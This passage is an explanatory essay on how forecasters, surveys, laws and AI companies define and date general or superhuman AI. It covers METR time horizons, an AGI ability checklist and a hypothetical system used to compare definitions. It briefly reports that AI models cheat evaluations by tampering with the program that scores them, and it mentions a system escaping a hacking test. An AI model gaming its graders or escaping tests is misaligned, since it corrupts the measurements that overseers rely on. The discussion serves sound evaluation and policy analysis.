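Finding one bad manuscript among the 722 would show that the model makes mistakes, but not how often. Mathematicians could estimate the error rate by checking 100 manuscripts chosen at random. If 3% of all the manuscripts contained errors, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%. A clean sample would be good evidence that the error rate was below about 3% for problems like these, but much weaker evidence about problems chosen to mislead the model. People had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its blind spot until their team trained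 a program to look for one.

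## Surveys, forecasts and policy thresholds

Forecasters, legislators and AI companies need tests that other people can apply, even though philosophers haven't settled what "superhuman" should mean. The tests they have written are evidence of how people already use the terms. The dates that forecasters attach to the tests are weaker evidence about future systems, because they depend so heavily on wording that two people who expect the same progress in AI could give dates decades apart.

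### Five tests and five dates

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has two well-known questions about general AI. The easier one is about a "weakly general" system. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, such a system must complete four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and score at least 90% on a set of puzzles that require knowledge of the world. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. In late July 2026, the forecasters' combined prediction was that such a system would arrive in August 2028.

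Metaculus requires one system to do all four tasks. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a count by Ethan Mollick in which only the Atari game remains, but he credits the other three tasks to different models, with GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the puzzles and GPT-4 the exam. The date may therefore depend partly on when someone tests a single system on the Atari game. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rated the Turing test as the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. KataGo's losses suggest this reasoning was sound, since its worst mistakes appeared only when someone was trying to cause them.

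The harder question is about the "first general AI system", which must pass a longer and tougher Turing test, assemble a model car from written instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve programming problems. Matuschak quotes a further clause, under which the system must be unified enough to explain its answers or report its progress on the model, so a bundle of specialised programs would not qualify. In July 2026, the combined forecast was October 2032. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, can be settled by a demonstration, by a majority vote of the question's author and two experts, or by a confident and credible statement from the developers, even without a demonstration.

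The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

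The condition is easy to overlook. An 80% chance of AGI this century, half of it before 2050, makes only a 40% chance by 2050. To reach 50% overall, one has to go to the point where the conditional probability is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between the two puts that point at about 2057. (This is rough, because medians from a whole panel need not fit together like one person's answers.)

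This AGI would also be less than superhuman. In a profession with 10,000 members, up to 1,000 could still be better than the system, and even the average member could be better at one task in ten. A footnote in the same article gives a different definition, close to Bostrom's superintelligence, under which the system must outperform the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

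AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, asks about two more events. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" arrives when the same is true of every *occupation*. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore things like jury service, where being human is itself a requirement, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the 50% dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says the dates moved to 2042 and 2098 in the next survey, which AI Impacts conducted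 in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Test | Whom the system must match or beat | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | A typical college-educated person | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | A typical college-educated person | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Human workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 |
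| AI Impacts, every occupation | Human workers | 2098 |

The dates range from 2028 to 2098, but harder tests don't always have later dates. The third test is harder than the fourth, because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would easily outperform most professionals on 90% of their non-physical tasks. Yet the third test's date is eight years earlier, so part of the spread must come from something other than difficulty.

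### Different words and different people

The surveys by AI Impacts help isolate the effect of wording, because the researchers gave different versions of a question to random subsets of the same population. In 2023, respondents predicted that full automation of occupations would come 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better than people. It should come no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too.

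Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, it is a framing effect, a kind of error that psychologists look for in students. But the questions differed in other ways. Before giving a date for full automation, people had to predict when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have led them to give a later date. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

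A smaller change in the wording of the question also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. The first group's answers implied a date 17 years away, and the second group's implied 34. This gap could arise without any respondent being inconsistent, but the two groups should have agreed because they were random samples.

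The same people can also give very different answers depending on the definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22% of them thought that AGI already exists, meaning a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only about 6% thought that ASI exists, meaning one that considerably exceeds the best experts in a wide range of fields. These answers are consistent, and the gap is expected because the definition of ASI is more demanding. The sample is small, though, so 6% is only about six people.

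Asking different groups the same question isolates differences between respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (generalists with excellent records of prediction) and 2037 among the public. On the institute's AGI question, the median was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

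Superforecasters are sometimes more cautious than AI experts about predicting rapid progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on the chance that AI will soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters put it at 8%. The pilot appears to be one that METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. It had only eight experts and ten superforecasters, so one or two unusual answers could have moved either figure.

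In these data, wording moved dates by 17 to 69 years, while the choice of respondents moved them by two to nine. The choice of respondents may matter more than this suggests, because surveys miss some groups. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey, received replies from about 10% and analysed 1,580 of them. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used for its list. Those researchers seem to expect faster change. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies.

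This would make the survey dates too late. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. Surveying more of the same kinds of people would not remove either error. In all three surveys up to 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America.

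The date also depends on how analysts process the survey responses. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that each respondent to AI Impacts gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to choose a curve to fit each respondent's answers, and then a way to combine thousands of curves into one.

Some survey questions require forecasters to predict what other forecasters will think. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of its panel would choose each description at the end of that year. Someone who answers 25% for rapid progress might be sure that progress will be slow but expect a quarter of the panel to misjudge it, so the answer can't be read as a one in four chance of rapid progress. After critics pointed this out, the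 institute reworded its report. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also objects that even the "slow" description was of something close to AGI, so respondents who expected less had no suitable option. The newer AGI question still depends on the panel's opinion, and its idea of what counts as outperforming a professional could change before 2050.

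Few surveys include questions about AI far above the human level, but Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that AI would be *vastly* better than people in all professions within a given time after high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. So most of these researchers distinguished beating people at everything from beating them by a wide margin, and thought the second might take decades longer.

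### How many failures a definition allows

None of the five tests rules out systematic errors. Each has a pass mark, so a system that always gets a certain kind of problem wrong will still pass if such problems are rare enough in the test. The choice of pass mark can also change the result greatly.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A simple curve through these two points gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

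*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^0.585),

where *h* is the time horizon at 50%. The same curve can be used to estimate what would happen at higher success rates:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

Only the first two figures are METR's. The last one extrapolates the curve much too far to be a real estimate, but it shows how steeply the task length can fall as the required success rate rises. A manager who checks all the work and can discard half of it might give this model a half-day task, while one who can't check anything might hesitate to give it any task. People also fail at long tasks, so a fair comparison would have to hold them to the same success rate.

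Horizons have lengthened quickly since. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, 18 days later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3.1 hours, close to the year-end forecast.

Cheating makes the choice of scoring rule matter even more. A model may pass a test by tampering with the program that marks it, which shows some ability but not that the model can do the task. METR calculated 50% time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating. It calls none of them robust. The largest is at least 24 times the smallest, and most of that difference comes from how success was defined.

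Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a different approach and test a list of separate abilities. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of work on mental tests. Each of ten abilities is worth 10%:

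| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

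Both models are now old, so their scores are more useful for understanding the definition than for judging current systems. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Its score of "57% of an AGI" depends on weighting all the abilities equally, and any score below 100% depends on the weights chosen. If we leave out long-term storage, GPT-5 scores 57 out of 90, or 63%. If we rate a system by its weakest ability, it scores 0%.

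*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that most of the debate about general intelligence in machines has ignored the research on human intelligence tests, which Hendrycks and colleagues do use. They say their definition concerns the abilities of an educated person, not the combined knowledge of all educated people, so it isn't meant for superhuman systems. Each ability can earn at most 10% of the total score, however far it exceeds the human level. But one could raise each pass mark from the level of an educated adult to that of the best specialist, which would give a definition of superhuman general intelligence that systems with uneven abilities wouldn't meet.

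The definition would still be comparative. Hendrycks and colleagues count some errors directly, by testing deduction and marking down systems that invent facts when retrieving from memory. But, like a percentile scale, a test calibrated to educated adults may not detect mistakes that most of them share, such as belief bias.

### Definitions in law and politics

Vague definitions matter more in legislation than in forecasting, because they leave courts to decide whether a company has broken the law.

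The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines artificial superintelligence roughly as a system that can pursue wide-ranging goals for long periods without supervision, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. A system that only matched people could satisfy the second condition, so superintelligence in this bill begins roughly where most researchers place AGI. The threshold is probably deliberately cautious, but a voter who hears that Congress is regulating superintelligence might imagine something much more powerful.

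The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, uses a higher standard. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is very close to Bostrom's definition. It calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this will be safe. The definition describes what the signatories fear clearly enough, but it would be hard to enforce as a rule because nobody can measure a system's performance until it has been built. A company might discover that it had broken the prohibition only after testing the finished system. An enforceable version would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computing power a company uses or a specific ability that an unfinished system already shows.

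The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Companies can hire an auditor without deciding whether anything they own is superintelligent, so such promises work about equally well under any definition. The bill and the statement are more helpful for understanding what the word means, and neither requires a system to reason without error.

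### Thresholds for specific dangers

AI companies' safety rules list particular abilities that would be dangerous and specify what the company must do when a model has them, mostly without using the term "superhuman general intelligence". In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level in September 2026. Anthropic has a separate threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, and in June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it.

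Neither threshold depends on general intelligence. A model can be dangerous without being general, as Carlsmith argued. A system could also qualify as general without posing any new danger. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, a forum post about the Metaculus questions, gives the hypothetical example of an existing model trained further on SAT questions, word puzzles and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

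Frequent failure can also matter less for safety thresholds. A surgeon who succeeded in only one operation out of 20 would endanger patients, but an attacker with the same success rate can keep trying. After 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A success rate far too low to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI could therefore be far above a sensible threshold for danger.

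### One system under four definitions

Suppose a company builds a system called Harbour and tests it on 100 types of cognitive task. On 97 of them, it produces better work than the best human expert in at least half of its attempts. On 70, it does so in at least 99 attempts out of 100. Nobody has compared it with a large organisation of experts. Its one known weakness is that it relies too heavily on promoters' figures when estimating what a public building will cost, so its estimates are about 30% too low. Any experienced builder could predict this error.

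| Definition | Is Harbour superhuman? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's, with a 50% success rate | Yes, if its margins are large |
| Genewein and colleagues' threshold for ASI | Unknown |
| Efficiency relative to people | No, at least on building costs |
| Ideal reasoning | No |

Whether Harbour meets Bostrom's definition depends on the success rate required. Ninety-seven task types out of 100 are "virtually all", but 70 are not, so Harbour no longer qualifies at a 99% success rate. If a project has ten steps of different types, chosen at random from the 100, the chance that all ten fall within the reliable 70 is about 2%. Harbour might therefore beat every expert at nearly every separate task and still be a poor choice to run a long project on its own.

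It is unknown whether Harbour qualifies as ASI, because it has only beaten individual experts, and a large organisation of experts could divide up the work and check it.

Harbour is not efficient relative to people at estimating building costs, because builders can predict the direction of its error. It may or may not be efficient at other tasks. Only one error is known, but that may be because few people have looked for others.

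On an ideal definition, Harbour fails as soon as anyone finds one mistake that it had the information to avoid. That verdict is less informative than it sounds, because Harbour would also fail if it made a thousand such mistakes, and every human expert it has beaten would fail too.

### Criteria for three purposes

Asking which of these verdicts is correct won't help anyone who has to make a decision about Harbour. It is more useful to write criteria for the decision. A forecaster might use this:

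> Before 1 January 2035, will one system that anyone can buy outperform the best competing expert on at least 95 of these 100 task types, in at least half of its attempts? The experts may use any tool that was on sale in 2025. An organisation with no stake in the result will run the test, and cheating counts as failure.

The main virtue here is that strangers who disagree about AI would agree on the answer. The criteria therefore specify the tasks, the date of the tools and the judge, and leave out anything that takes years to establish, such as the absence of predictable mistakes. If Harbour's results held up in that test, the answer would be yes, but that would be little evidence of whether Harbour was safe or wise.

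A safety threshold for hacking might look like this:

> Testers will give the system the best available tools and disable its refusals, both regularly during training and before release. If it breaks into a defended copy of a real network even once in 60 attempts, or if the tests are inconclusive, the company will restrict access until outside experts approve its safeguards.

The test uses 60 attempts because a system with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 60 only about 5% of the time. It would fail all of 20 attempts about 36% of the time, so a test of that length might miss it. Cheating counts towards this threshold, because a system that escapes the test to get its result has shown an ability that the testers were worried about. Harbour's 97 wins don't show whether it meets this threshold unless hacking was one of the 100 task types, and even then an average over ordinary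 tasks could hide what it does on the most dangerous one.

Someone deciding whether to follow Harbour's advice needs criteria for one kind of question at a time:

> Decision-makers should follow the system on this kind of question if outsiders have checked a random sample of its answers and found at least 98% of them right, it does better than the people who would otherwise decide, and a serious search for predictable mistakes has been done and any it found have been corrected.

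Harbour could meet this standard on many questions, even building costs, because a steady lean is easy to correct once people know about it. If estimates are 30% too low, dividing each one by 0.7 corrects them on average, so an estimate of £7 million becomes £10 million. An unknown lean is more dangerous, which is why the criteria require a search as well as a sample. The system's own explanations may not reveal it. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 61% of researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 could learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. No sample of checked answers exists for questions such as whether Erik should stay with his mother, so these criteria never justify deferring to Harbour on them, however many experts it has beaten.

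The last two sets of criteria also call for opposite responses to doubt. If releasing a dangerous system would be 50 times as bad as holding back a harmless one, the system is worth holding back whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. If following wrong advice would be 50 times as bad as ignoring right advice, the advice is worth following only when the chance that it is right exceeds 50 in 51, or about 98%. So a company that is unsure what Harbour can do should assume that it can hack a network, but a city council that is equally unsure should not let it choose the site of a hospital.
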